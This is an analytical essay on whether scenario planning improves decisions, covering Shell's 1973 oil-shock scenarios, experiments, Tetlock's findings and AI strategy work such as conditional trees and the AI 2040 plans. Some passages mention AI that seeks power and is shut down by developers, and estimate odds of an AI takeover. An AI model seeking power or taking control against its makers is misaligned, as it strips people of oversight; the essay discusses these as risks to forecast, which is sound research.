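People who write exploratory scenarios can also reply that they never meant them as forecasts, though Kokotajlo and his co-authors can't say this about *AI 2027*, since they were aiming for predictive accuracy. On this view, scenarios succeed if the people who use them make better decisions than they otherwise would have, even if none of the stories comes true. The claim that scenarios improve decisions is causal and needs its own evidence.

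### Shell and the 1973 oil shock

Much of scenario planning's reputation comes from its use at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. In the usual account, Shell's planners had imagined an oil crisis, so its managers were ready when Arab producers cut supplies in October 1973 and the price of oil roughly quadrupled.

Pierre Wack, the best known of the planners, wanted to change how managers thought. According to Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis*, Wack believed that managers act rationally based on their *mental model*, their picture of how the world works. If that picture is out of date, a better price forecast won't help much, because managers will interpret it using the same assumptions.

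*‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’*, by the historian Thomas Turnbull (2022), describes the planning system that Wack had to contend with at Shell. The Unified Planning Machine extended past results six years into the future and had no way to allow for unexpected events. In September 1972, Wack warned senior managers of a major break in the oil market, probably around a meeting that OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, had planned for 1975. The crisis came two years earlier, in 1973.

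The planners were further off on prices. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*, Michael Jefferson (2022) recalls that in January 1971 they apparently couldn't imagine oil costing more than $2.75 a barrel by 1975. By January 1973, their most extreme scenario, "Energy Crisis", had a price of $6.15. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist a year later, says he had privately guessed $10 to $12, which was about right.

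Shell's planners wrote the January 1973 scenarios to help the company survive "in a wide range of futures", but the actual oil price fell far outside the range they covered. A set of exploratory scenarios can fail in this way even if nobody calls any one of them likely, and even if $6.15 wasn't a wrong forecast because scenarios aren't forecasts. The planners did better on the type of event, since three of their scenarios included a sudden break in oil prices and supplies before 1980.

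Historians disagree about whether any of this changed what Shell did. Bretton Fosbrook doubts that it affected the company's operations and considers the story more a product of business schools than of business history. In Fosbrook's account, Wack's reputation owes a lot to later self-promotion and to associates who sold management books. Turnbull welcomes this scepticism but found evidence in Wack's papers that the scenarios influenced the company. For example, Shell's leaders decided to warn the governments of oil-importing countries, and Wack and others were visiting them in October 1973, shortly before the embargo. But other oil companies gave similar warnings, so Shell might have done the same without the scenarios.

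One of the clearest effects participants describe was an expensive mistake. In one of the 1971 scenarios, coal and nuclear power supplied a much larger share of the world's energy. Jimmy Davidson, the head of planning, later said that his team's work led directly to Shell's investments in both. In 1973, Shell bought half of a company developing a new type of nuclear reactor. Shell later concluded that nobody could build the reactor profitably, and its partner, Gulf, bought it out in 1981. If Fosbrook is right, the scenarios deserve neither credit for Shell's response to the oil crisis nor blame for the reactor investment.

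Jefferson also describes a success. Around 1975, Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion because demand seemed to be recovering. His team's scenarios for the next few years helped him persuade its planners that customers were only rebuilding their stocks. But a good economist might have noticed this without scenarios, and we can't check whether the planners would have been persuaded without them. People could also foresee the oil crisis without Shell's method. The historian Madureira credits three men with guessing what was coming, including James Akins, an American diplomat.

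### What the experiments measured

By 1981, 38% of America's 1,000 largest companies reported using scenario planning. Yet *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) found only three earlier experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, and all the participants were students.

Two of these experiments measured confidence and got opposite results. In 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that business students gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins after using scenarios, meaning they had become less confident. In 1996, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek asked psychology students for forecasts up to five decades ahead, on subjects such as world population and Chicago's murder rate. Students who had read scenarios were more confident than a control group. Schoemaker had no control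 group, and his students knew more about their topics, so either difference might explain the conflict. Becoming less confident is an improvement only for people who were overconfident before.

In the remaining experiment, from 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenarios reduced *framing bias*, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. For example, people may like a plan described as saving 200 of 600 jobs but reject the same plan when it is described as losing 400. Reducing this bias is useful because it makes choices more consistent, but consistent choices can still be wrong. Meissner and Wulf's students also rated their decisions as better, but this is much weaker evidence, because people who have just put effort into a structured exercise have a reason to believe that it helped.

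Phadnis and his co-authors ran three studies with people who do this kind of planning. American transport agencies invited company executives, officials and other experts to one-day workshops to advise on which roads, railways and ports to invest in over the next 30 years. Each expert first said whether the agency should make each investment, or which approach it should take. The researchers then randomly assigned each expert one of three or four scenarios. Each group discussed how useful the investments would be in its scenario, and after lunch the groups compared conclusions. The experts answered the same questions again at the end of the day, and in two studies also before lunch.

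At a state transport department, participants had changed 55% of their judgements by the end of the day, and at a port they had changed 69%. Average confidence at the port hardly moved, from 81.1% to 81.4%, because the increases and decreases cancelled out. The 55% and 69% figures include even small changes in confidence. The studies also had no control group, and some answers would probably have changed anyway when people saw the same questions again a few days later.

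The answers from before lunch show the effect of a single scenario. Among the port experts who changed their view of an investment that suited their scenario, 63% became more favourable to it, compared with 47% for all changed judgements. Among those who changed their view of an investment that was a waste of money in their scenario, 69% became less favourable, compared with 53% overall. This is a little worrying, because the experts got their scenarios at random, so getting a particular scenario was no evidence that it was more likely. Someone who reads *AI 2027* and no other scenario may react in the same way.

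In the third study, 27 experts at a federal agency chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure.

| Way of investing | Before the workshop | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Build specific projects (least flexible) | 65% | 50% |
| Second option | 15% | 15% |
| Third option | 12% | 23% |
| Set money aside for that kind of infrastructure (most flexible) | 7% | 11% |

The shift towards flexibility is the most promising result, since scenario planners usually recommend keeping options open. But it is less certain than it looks, because the researchers' statistical tests treat the 351 answers as independent when each expert gave 13 of them. Flexibility also isn't always better. A region that urgently needs a bridge is worse off for every year the money sits in reserve. The investments are meant to last decades, so nobody could say at the time whether the new choices were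 wiser than the old ones, and Phadnis and colleagues don't claim that they were.

### Profits and success stories

The main evidence that scenario planning improves results, as opposed to changing opinions, is a 2001 study by Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis. They compared companies in two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, and found that those using scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital. Profit is closer to what a company wants than confidence is, but the comparison can't show whether scenario planning caused the higher profits. Successful companies can more easily afford to send managers to workshops, and well-run companies may both plan more and earn more. Phadnis and colleagues make the same objection.

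When researchers from RAND, a policy research organisation, reviewed 52 works for the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), they found no other study of this kind. They concluded that there was "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits that people often claim. Some smaller studies did report benefits. At a California water agency, for example, managers and others who attended scenario workshops understood the risks of climate change better afterwards and changed their views on how to respond. But this is again evidence of a change of mind, and the researchers don't report whether the agency then managed its water better.

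Most of the literature on scenario planning consists of case studies. In *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention*, Gerard Hodgkinson and Mark Healey call such success stories "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint", because they don't show when the technique fails or why it works. Schoemaker, who wrote the three most cited journal articles on scenario planning, has called the evidence for its usefulness "anecdotal". Wright, Cairns and colleagues support the method, but they agree in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* (2019) that practitioners rarely report failures. Suppose 100 companies try scenario planning, it makes no difference, and 20 of them do unusually well by luck. If those 20 become case studies and nobody writes about the other 80, the technique will look effective.

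Some researchers avoid the problem by choosing an easier test. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, count scenario planning as working if it changes how managers think about an issue. That test suits their aim of studying how workshops affect people, but it doesn't help an organisation decide whether to pay for a workshop, because the managers' new ideas may be worse than their old ones.

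In a better experiment, researchers could randomly divide 60 teams of officials into three groups. For a day, one group would work with scenarios, another would practise estimating probabilities, and the third would have ordinary discussions. Every team would then make decisions in a simulation, such as the strategy games that intelligence researchers used to test counterfactual forecasts. Because a good decision can turn out badly by chance, the researchers would run each team's choices through the simulation many times and compare the average results. This would measure the quality of decisions, though doing well in a game wouldn't prove that scenarios help with real policy.

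### Tetlock's scenario exercises

The strongest evidence against scenario planning comes from Philip Tetlock's long study of expert forecasters, discussed in the previous section. Consultants recommend scenarios to correct overconfidence, so Tetlock had some of the experts work through detailed scenarios about the break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. The economist Bryan Caplan summarised the results in an Econlib post (2006).

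Before the exercise, each expert's probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they must when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts had imagined specific paths, such as Quebec leaving and Alberta then considering joining the United States, and each path seemed more likely once they had pictured it. This is closely related to the conjunction fallacy. The experts also raised their probabilities for events that didn't happen, which made their forecasts less accurate.

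The effect was larger for stories about change than for stories in which things stayed much the same, and it grew as the stories became more detailed. It was also larger for experts on the topic than for amateurs, and larger for foxes than for hedgehogs. An open-minded specialist can think of many believable ways for Canada to fall apart and takes each of them seriously, while a hedgehog dismisses most of them. Foxes were normally the better forecasters, so the exercise did the most damage to the judgement of people who usually forecast well.

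Pointing out the error didn't fully correct it. LeCompte reports that hedgehogs tended to return to their original forecasts, while foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had formed during the exercise.

| Outcome | Before | After the exercise | Rescaled to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada stays together | 70% | 65% | 41% |
| Quebec leaves and the rest stays together | 20% | 48% | 30% |
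| Canada breaks up further | 10% | 45% | 28% |

Rescaling makes the numbers consistent again, but it lowers the expert's probability that Canada stays together from 70% to 41%, even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada. Canada did stay together, so the squared penalty on that outcome alone rises from 0.09 to 0.35.

Some scenario planners would reply that they never asked for probabilities. Wright and colleagues defend judging scenarios by their plausibility, drawing on the economist George Shackle's theory that people judge each outcome by how much it would surprise them. Several incompatible outcomes can all be unsurprising, just as three different suspects can all be believable, and thinking of another outcome doesn't make the others more surprising. A total of 158% would then not be a contradiction.

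A group can call scenarios plausible without assigning probabilities while it is only listing possibilities. Once it has to decide which ones to spend money on, it also needs to estimate how likely they are. Suppose a disaster would cost a company $100 million, and full protection costs $20 million. Judged by the average loss alone, the protection is worth buying if the disaster has a 28% chance of happening, but not if it has a 10% chance.

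### People who consider too few possibilities

Tetlock's experts mostly started with consistent probabilities, which then became inconsistent. Scenarios might still help people who have planned for a single future without considering what would happen if it didn't occur. Shell's managers did this when they relied on the Unified Planning Machine, and raising their near-zero probability of a crisis would have made their forecasts more accurate.

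There is some evidence of such a benefit. Tetlock found that scenario exercises about past events reduced hindsight bias. Experts who had remembered their forecasts as more accurate than they were partly corrected those memories. This was true of both foxes and hedgehogs. Remembering a forecast more accurately is useful to anyone who wants to learn from a mistake.

The Good Judgment Project trained some forecasters to develop scenarios and others to reason about probability. The training took less than an hour a year. In *Better forecasting*, Collins calls it a rare exception to the generally limited evidence that training can correct people's biases. But the scenario course also taught people to make their probabilities add up to 100%, which participants in Tetlock's exercises had failed to do. Its success is therefore better evidence for combining scenarios with probability checks than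 for using scenarios alone.

The people who most need to consider more possibilities seem to respond least to scenarios. In Tetlock's exercises, hedgehogs changed their judgements less than foxes. In the transport workshops, a single scenario changed about 36% of the judgements that experts had been most certain of, compared with roughly 70% of the others. Part of that gap exists only because someone who is already certain can't become more so. The European Environment Agency notes that managers may also reject a scenario that describes a threat they can do nothing about.

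The scenarios themselves may not be very surprising either. In the most common method, a team picks the two most important uncertainties and combines their extremes to get four stories. Critics say this screens out strange developments because they look inconsistent. A US commission that warned before 2001 of major terrorist attacks examined 20 scenario studies of national security and found that all of them mostly extended existing worries. The Centre for Future Generations took a similar risk when it discarded combinations of AI developments that it considered inconsistent or implausible.

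### Scenario planning for AI

Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, argues that planners shouldn't rely on one forecast of AI because nobody has shown that they can forecast it reliably. AI researchers disagree widely with one another, and their survey answers depend on the wording of the question. Forecasters usually start from how often similar events have happened, but there are no earlier transitions to superhuman AI to count. In a tournament on existential risks, superforecasters and subject experts debated for months and still didn't agree about the risk from AI. Katzke therefore suggests testing each strategy against several futures, as a complement to forecasting.

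This is a good argument against relying entirely on one date, but it doesn't show that scenarios lead to better choices, because one method's weakness doesn't make another reliable. AI forecasters also differ in accuracy, as Benjamin Todd's 2026 review found, so their disagreement isn't a reason to treat them all alike.

The number of possible futures is another difficulty. Katzke describes a study that used 14 features, such as how quickly AI advances and which country leads, that could combine in 15,116,544 ways. The researchers surveyed experts about each feature and used a computer to reduce the combinations to four scenarios. Katzke points out that these scenarios therefore depended on the same expert forecasts that the method was meant to supplement.

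The comparison is easy to do by hand when there are only a few futures. This example uses three that Katzke takes from the economist Anton Korinek, in which AGI arrives in about 5 years, in about 20 years, or not in the foreseeable future. The strategies and the scores out of 10 are invented.

| Strategy | AGI in 5 years | AGI in 20 years | Business as usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency rules for AI companies | 9 | 3 | 2 |
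| A university programme in AI safety | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| A government team that tests AI models | 6 | 6 | 4 |

The table shows what scenario planning can do well. Someone who thought only about AGI in 20 years would choose the university programme and might never notice that it is nearly useless if AGI comes in 5 years. The testing team is never a bad choice, though it isn't the best one in the first two futures.

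Choosing between the strategies still requires probabilities. If the three futures have chances of 30%, 40% and 30%, the university programme has the best average, at 5.7, and the testing team averages 5.4. If the chances are 50%, 30% and 20%, emergency rules come first at 5.8, the testing team averages 5.6, and the university programme comes last at 4.4. Katzke accepts that when no strategy works in every future, planners have to judge which futures are more likely.

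Tetlock's results suggest how this could go wrong. An official might start with the first set of probabilities, spend a day acting out a vivid story about AGI in 5 years, and leave with the second set. The official would then switch from the university programme to emergency rules without having learned anything about AI. AI strategists may be especially prone to this, since many are specialists who enjoy taking unusual futures seriously and write about them in great detail.

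Canada did not break up, however, so anything that made a break-up seem more likely was bound to make the forecasts in these exercises worse. The same may not be true for AI. Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, so a vivid story about fast progress might have made their forecasts more accurate. That would have been luck, because the story would have raised their forecasts even if progress had stalled.

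Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, contrast planners who think the future allows only judgements of plausibility with forecasters who think they can calculate odds. In *A Better Crystal Ball* (Scoblic and Tetlock, 2020), they propose combining the two approaches. RAND and Metaculus have since developed a method for this called *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*. Planners identify developments that are uncertain and important to a policy, and forecasters then estimate the probabilities. One of RAND and Metaculus's examples is the question of how AI will change now that companies sell agents as desktop products.

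A simpler precaution, which any group can take, is for each member to write down a probability for every future, including "something else", before anyone reads the scenarios and again at the end of the day. If the new numbers add up to more than 100%, the group goes back to the first set and changes a number only when someone can name a fact or an argument that justifies it. For example, members could raise a probability because they learned that the law allows something, but not because they now find the story easier to picture.

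## Keeping a track record for strategy built on scenarios

Writing down probabilities before a scenario workshop protects a group's forecasts, but the group's decisions are much harder to grade. A government may choose its overall approach to advanced AI once or twice in a decade and then wait years for the result. Other governments and the AI companies may affect that result as much as the plan does, and nobody can see what a different plan would have achieved. If a country restricts exports of AI chips and its rival falls behind, the restrictions may have worked, or the rival might have fallen behind anyway.

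### How many decisions it takes

Suppose one team's strategic choices turn out well 60% of the time, while a team that flipped a coin would do well 50% of the time. An evaluator wants an 80% chance of recognising the better team and only a 5% chance of crediting a coin-flipper with skill. The evaluator then needs this many independent decisions:

[(1.645 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.842 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 152

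In the normal distribution, 1.645 and 0.842 correspond to 5% and 80%. A team that makes three major choices a year would need about 50 years to make enough of them. After ten choices, it could pass the test only with nine or more successes, because a coin-flipper gets at least eight about 5.5% of the time, which is above the 5% limit. A team with a true success rate of 60% would reach nine less than 5% of the time.

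Larger differences take fewer decisions to detect. An evaluator needs about 37 decisions to tell a 70% success rate from 50%, and about 15 for an 80% rate. But the figure of 152 for the 60% team is optimistic, since it assumes the evaluator already knows the comparison rate. If the evaluator also has to measure a rival team's rate, they need about 300 decisions from each team.

The decisions also have to be independent. Suppose 150 decisions come in groups of five, and each group relies on one shared assumption about when AGI will arrive. If outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the 150 decisions provide only as much information as 50 independent ones.

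### Finding indicators that matter

A team has far more forecasts to grade if it also forecasts events leading up to each outcome. Forecasting four indicators for each of three branches every quarter for two years produces 96 forecasts. They overlap too much to count as 96 separate tests, but the first results arrive within months. But the team risks forecasting whatever is easy to measure and building an excellent record on questions that don't affect its strategy.

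The Forecasting Research Institute worked on this problem from May 2022 to October 2023. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person first gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. They then named events, each at least 10% likely, that would greatly change this probability. A *conditional tree* links such events to the outcome and shows how much each event raises or lowers the outcome's probability.

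The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers used these quick answers to choose most of the questions for a slower survey, with about 20 minutes per question. They then ranked the questions by *value of information*, which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn about the final outcome from the answer. With c for the indicator and U for the final outcome, it is:

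value = P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

D(new, old) = new × ln(new ÷ old) + (1 − new) × ln((1 − new) ÷ (1 − old))

D is the improvement in logarithmic score that a forecaster expects from replacing the old probability with the new one. To compare people who start with very different probabilities, the researchers divided the value by the value of learning U itself, which is the most anyone could gain.

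For example, one superforecaster gave extinction a 0.1% chance. They saw a 0.5% chance that by 2030 AI systems would stop large numbers of people from voting, travelling or using their money. If that happened, they would raise their extinction estimate to 10%. If it didn't, the estimate would have to fall to 0.05%. The value of information is then 0.00198, which is 25% of the maximum possible value of 0.00791. By contrast, an event with a 40% chance that would raise the estimate from 0.1% to 0.15% has only 1% of the maximum value.

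| Indicator | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and experts think the world's response hasn't reduced the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI stops many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind current AI, doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
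| Developers shut down an expensive AI because it seeks power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| AI spending is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The best of ten popular questions from forecasting sites scored only 0.3% with the superforecasters. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, questions that came from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. This is good evidence that popular questions aren't the best for a strategy team, although the sites never tried to maximise value of information.

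The ranking is much less reliable. The superforecaster in the example accounts for most of the 3.6% in the table, and the other seven averaged about 0.5% on the same question. The quick first round was also a poor guide to the experts' views. A question about AI buying goods by itself, which the researchers had picked at random from the lower half, came second among the experts' 2030 questions. The experts, who on average put the risk of extinction at 17%, got most of their information from questions that resolve decades from now, when it would be too late to change many plans.

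The first deadlines are in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking from then on whether forecasters change their minds as much as they expected. Until someone checks, the scores measure only what people say would persuade them. There is already reason to doubt what they say, because two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk between July 2023 and spring 2024, although none of the deadlines had passed. The researchers suggest that recent events or the exercise of thinking through scenarios may have caused the increase. If the exercise caused it, the increase resembles the effect Tetlock found in his experiments with scenarios.

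A strategy team also needs to know why an indicator changes the risk. The experts thought extinction would be more than twice as likely if AI had restricted people's rights on a large scale by 2030 than if it hadn't. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary found this surprising, since such a warning might frighten governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that a similar group in another study expected warnings involving mass deaths or damage to lower the risk. The same kind of event could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how people respond to it.

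Anyone can now forecast some of these questions. Metaculus's *Conditional Trees* (2024) has the extinction question, four of the most informative indicators, and a conditional pair linking each indicator to extinction.

### Connecting scenarios to short-run questions

A single indicator can mislead, so Scoblic and Tetlock recommend *question clusters*, sets of short-run questions whose answers together suggest which scenario is emerging. Each question should be so precise that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant, and the questions in a cluster should cover different subjects. Their example uses RAND's four scenarios for China in 2050, which range from triumph to collapse. For the triumphant scenario, they suggest asking whether China will control a disputed island by the end of 2020, whether its economy will grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its international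 television network will overtake Voice of America among African audiences.

A change in the forecasts can give early warning. If good forecasters raise the chance of China taking the island from 10% to 20%, the US Navy can act on that immediately. But the question about growth would have been a poor indicator. Hardly anyone had expected China's economy to grow by 10% in 2023, so the actual growth of about 5% provided almost no evidence about whether China would be triumphant in 2050.

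Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a simpler version of the method in its Foretell project. In *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today*, Aiken and Page (2020) started with two uncertainties, how US-China relations would change and whether the AI industry would grow or shrink. These allowed four scenarios for 2025, but the team left out the one with better relations and a shrinking industry because it seemed unlikely.

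| Scenario for 2025 | US–China relations | AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Tense Economic-Security Balance | Worse | Growing fast |
| Virtually Integrated | Better | Growing fast |
| Domestic & Securitized | Worse | Shrinking |

Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, explain how the project connected these stories to numbers. The team broke each scenario into trends, such as rising tensions, and chose statistics for each trend, such as trade and visas. About 1,000 forecasters, mostly graduate students, predicted the statistics. The team then compared their forecasts with a projection of past data:

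trend departure = (crowd forecast − projection) ÷ width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

For 2021, the crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion, $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the confidence interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of 0.9 toward higher tensions. The average departure across four measures of tension was 0.6, but it rises to 0.8 if trade gets half the weight and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace get a tenth. Page and colleagues decided not to combine the trends into one number for each scenario, because their choice of trends and weights would have affected it too much.

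CSET's first results were encouraging, with an average error over 16 statistics of 0.34 for the crowd and about 0.55 for the projections. The crowd did better on eight, worse on three and about the same on five. For trade in 2020, the crowd forecast $510 billion and the projection was $635 billion, while the actual figure was $560 billion. Sixteen is a small sample, and for some questions forecasters could see part of the data before they answered.

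Two of the crowd's worst misses matter more for the scenarios than the average does. The forecasters expected the Defense Department to spend well above the projection on AI contracts and grants, but it spent less than projected. Page and colleagues had counted higher defence spending as a sign of both scenarios in which tensions increase, which the crowd's forecasts had suggested were the two most likely.

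By 2025, the AI industry was booming and tensions had increased, so the general direction was right even though this sign had been wrong. This result covers only one scenario set and doesn't show whether Foretell improved any policy. In January 2022, the project became part of INFER, a larger forecasting programme for the US government. To assess the project's effect on policy, an evaluator would need to know what officials planned to do if a forecast changed, and whether they did it.

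### What to write down beforehand

A strategy team can make its decisions much easier to review by recording five things in advance: the probability of each branch, the indicator that would signal that branch, the action the team will take if it appears, the results the team expects from acting and from not acting, and a review date. Page and colleagues point out that people who disagree about which branch is likely can still agree on what to do if the indicator appears.

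Suppose a government office inspects new AI models before companies release them. In January 2027, it has to decide how many inspectors to hire. It thinks the number of new models will depend on how much AI speeds up progress at the leading company. An outside evaluator estimates this speedup. All the numbers here are invented.

| Speed-up by December 2027 | Probability | Signal: estimate on 30 June | Action on 1 July | Models inspected if it acts | If it hires nobody |
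|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast: at least 3 times | 50% | 2 or more | Hire 40 | 90% | 30% |
| Moderate: 1.5 to 3 times | 35% | 1.3 to 2 | Hire 10 | 80% | 50% |
| Slow: below 1.5 times | 15% | Below 1.3 | Hire nobody | 85% | 85% |

The percentages in the last two columns are for models released from July to December. The office also records that training an inspector should take six weeks. The deputy director disagrees about the probabilities of the branches and writes down 25%, 55% and 20%. A few more inspectors are unlikely to change the speed of AI research within six months, so the office can treat the branches as outside its control.

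The June estimate is 1.6, which is in the middle range. The office had put the chance of a middle-range reading at 20% in the fast branch, 60% in the moderate branch and 25% in the slow one. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the fast branch falls from 50% to 29%, and that of the moderate branch rises from 35% to 60%. The office hires ten inspectors, as planned.

At the review in January 2028, the latest estimate is 2.1, so the moderate branch has happened instead of the fast one. The deputy gave that outcome 55% and the office gave it 35%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.6 in the deputy's favour. This counts slightly against the office, which had given the fast branch only an even chance. The office's signal also worked, since hiring 40 people would have been a mistake.

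The more serious failure was in the branch that happened. The office had expected to inspect 80% of new models but inspected 11 of 20, or 55%. Training the new inspectors took until mid-November instead of mid-August. By then companies had released 14 models, and the existing staff had inspected five. The new inspectors helped inspect all six later models, so ten people were probably enough, but they started too late.

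The office can also use the review to estimate what would have happened under the option it rejected, hiring nobody. Until November, it had no trained new staff and inspected 36% of the models, compared with the 50% it had expected without hiring. At that rate, hiring nobody would have led to about 7 inspections instead of 11. This estimate is rough, because training the newcomers probably took up some of the existing staff's time, but it is much better than a guess made after the fact. The office also now knows that it needs a signal by February if it wants inspectors ready in July.

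### Scenario scrutiny

The office's table would not have revealed that a plan could never work. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing for this by having anyone who recommends a policy write a plausible story in which someone tries it and it makes the world better. At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether every government and company is doing what best serves its interests. If the writer can't produce such a story, the policy probably has a serious flaw.

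Writing the scenario helped its writers find a flaw in their own work. They wanted the United States and China to agree to pause AI development before either had a superhuman coder, but they realised that a reliable agreement would be much harder without technology to verify it, most of which didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop that technology earlier in the story, and it became one of their policy priorities.

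Their criticism of liability laws is less convincing. If OpenBrain doesn't know whether it can trust Agent-4 and a Chinese rival is two months behind, the company probably won't base its decision on the prospect of a lawsuit. But this shows only that liability doesn't solve the problem in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project accepts that someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI could reasonably choose another story, in which the courts still work and liability matters. A critic could therefore make almost any policy fail by choosing the story, so critics need to justify the story they choose.

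One reader objected that a test based on incentives is unreliable because President Trump's tariffs and export policies didn't seem to follow any consistent national interest. The AI Futures Project replied that a plan that needs a major actor to act against its incentives isn't necessarily bad, but its author should explain why the actor would do so. Another reader noted that every story depends on certain people having the authority to decide, and that many AI policies fail because nobody has the authority to pause development or enforce a rule.

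Most of a strategy built on scenarios can't earn a track record directly, because a good story doesn't show that a policy is good. The paper compares the story to the blueprint that a builder has to submit with a bid. But individual objections to a strategy can later prove right or wrong. For example, the claim that the two governments need new verification technology to reach a lasting agreement would look wrong if they reached one without it. The claim would gain support if talks failed because neither side could check on the other.

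Researchers could test the whole method on ordinary policies. They could take 40 proposals that governments are about to try, choose 20 at random, and ask reviewers to write a scenario for each before listing its likely problems. Other reviewers would list problems for the remaining 20 without writing scenarios. Two years later, the researchers could count how many of the problems each group listed had occurred and how many problems each group had missed.

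### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The project's own recommendation is a harder case. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarises it as a story. In 2029, the American president proposes cooperation and China accepts. Both countries declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training. By the end of that year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its computing power. Research resumes in 2030, almost entirely in public. AI matches the best human experts by 2035, when a second pause begins, and the careful move towards superintelligence starts in 2040.

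The authors recommend the plan, predict what would happen if governments carried it out, and compare it with other plans. Lifland estimated the chances of avoiding a takeover, in which AI with goals its makers didn't intend gains control. His estimates are for a plan that starts in early 2029, and he says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers. The last column shows the range of five authors' estimates.

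| Plan | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China's AI projects and use the lead for safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through domestic regulation | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company uses some of its lead for safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | 25% | 25–50% |

An evaluator can score the last column, since at most one of these plans will happen. But by the authors' estimates, there is at least an 85% chance that Plan A won't happen, which would void the 72% forecast for it. If governments race and a takeover follows, there may be nobody left to score the forecast for Plan D. If they race and no takeover follows, that counts somewhat against Lifland's 25% for Plan D but is no evidence about Plan A.

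It can be reasonable to recommend a plan that probably won't happen. Suppose work on Plan A raises its chance by one percentage point, entirely at the expense of Plan D. By Lifland's numbers, the chance of avoiding a takeover rises by 0.01 × (72 − 25), or about half a percentage point. Moving the same probability from Plan D to domestic regulation would gain only 0.2 points. Working on domestic regulation would therefore be better only if the same effort raised its chance more than about 2.4 times as much. Plan A's proponents could record now how much they expect their work to change each plan's chance, and later compare those estimates with what officials say influenced their decisions.

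Several parts of the plan can be tested without a treaty. Two friendly governments could try out the inspections, with one hiding some chips and the other trying to find them. Engineers could run secret training jobs in a datacentre fitted with the proposed monitoring devices and see how many the devices detect. If inspectors regularly missed far more than 1% of the chips, the first year of the agreement would need a new design regardless of the politics.

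The politics may be the weaker part of the plan. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan would be unacceptable in Washington because it offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, while a deal that kept America far ahead would look to Beijing like containment. On this view, better inspections wouldn't rescue the talks. *AI 2040* puts more weight on inspections, and in its story for Plan C, a deal fails because America won't admit Chinese inspectors. If serious talks begin and then fail, the reason will be evidence about whether Friedman or *AI 2040* understood the problem better.

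An evaluator should save a dated copy of all these estimates. Hamamoto notes that the authors were still revising the website in late September 2026, and Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that Kokotajlo had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. Revising an estimate is fine, but the record should include both the old and new numbers.

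### Is a track record possible?

Sceptics can accept everything in the inspection example and still say that only the forecasts in it were graded. The office misjudged the speed of AI and the length of a training course. The example can't show whether hiring ten inspectors was the best use of the money, because nobody tried the alternatives, and it covers one such decision, far fewer than 150. On this view, a "good strategist" is at most a good forecaster whose plans happened to succeed.

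A review can grade three more things. The first is process, meaning whether the office acted on its signal as it had promised. This office did, while another might have ignored an inconvenient estimate. The second is warning time, meaning how long before the last useful moment for action the signal arrived. Here it arrived on the day the inspectors should already have been at work, which was too late however accurate it was. The third is robustness across branches. The office had expected its plan to cover at least 80% of new models in every branch, but that minimum proved wrong in the first real test.

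These grades are useful but easy to inflate. A team that raises the alarm every month will always have warned in time, so the review has to count false alarms too. A plan can look robust because its authors chose only mild branches. A careful process is worth rewarding only if it leads to better results, and experiments on scenario planning haven't shown that it does.

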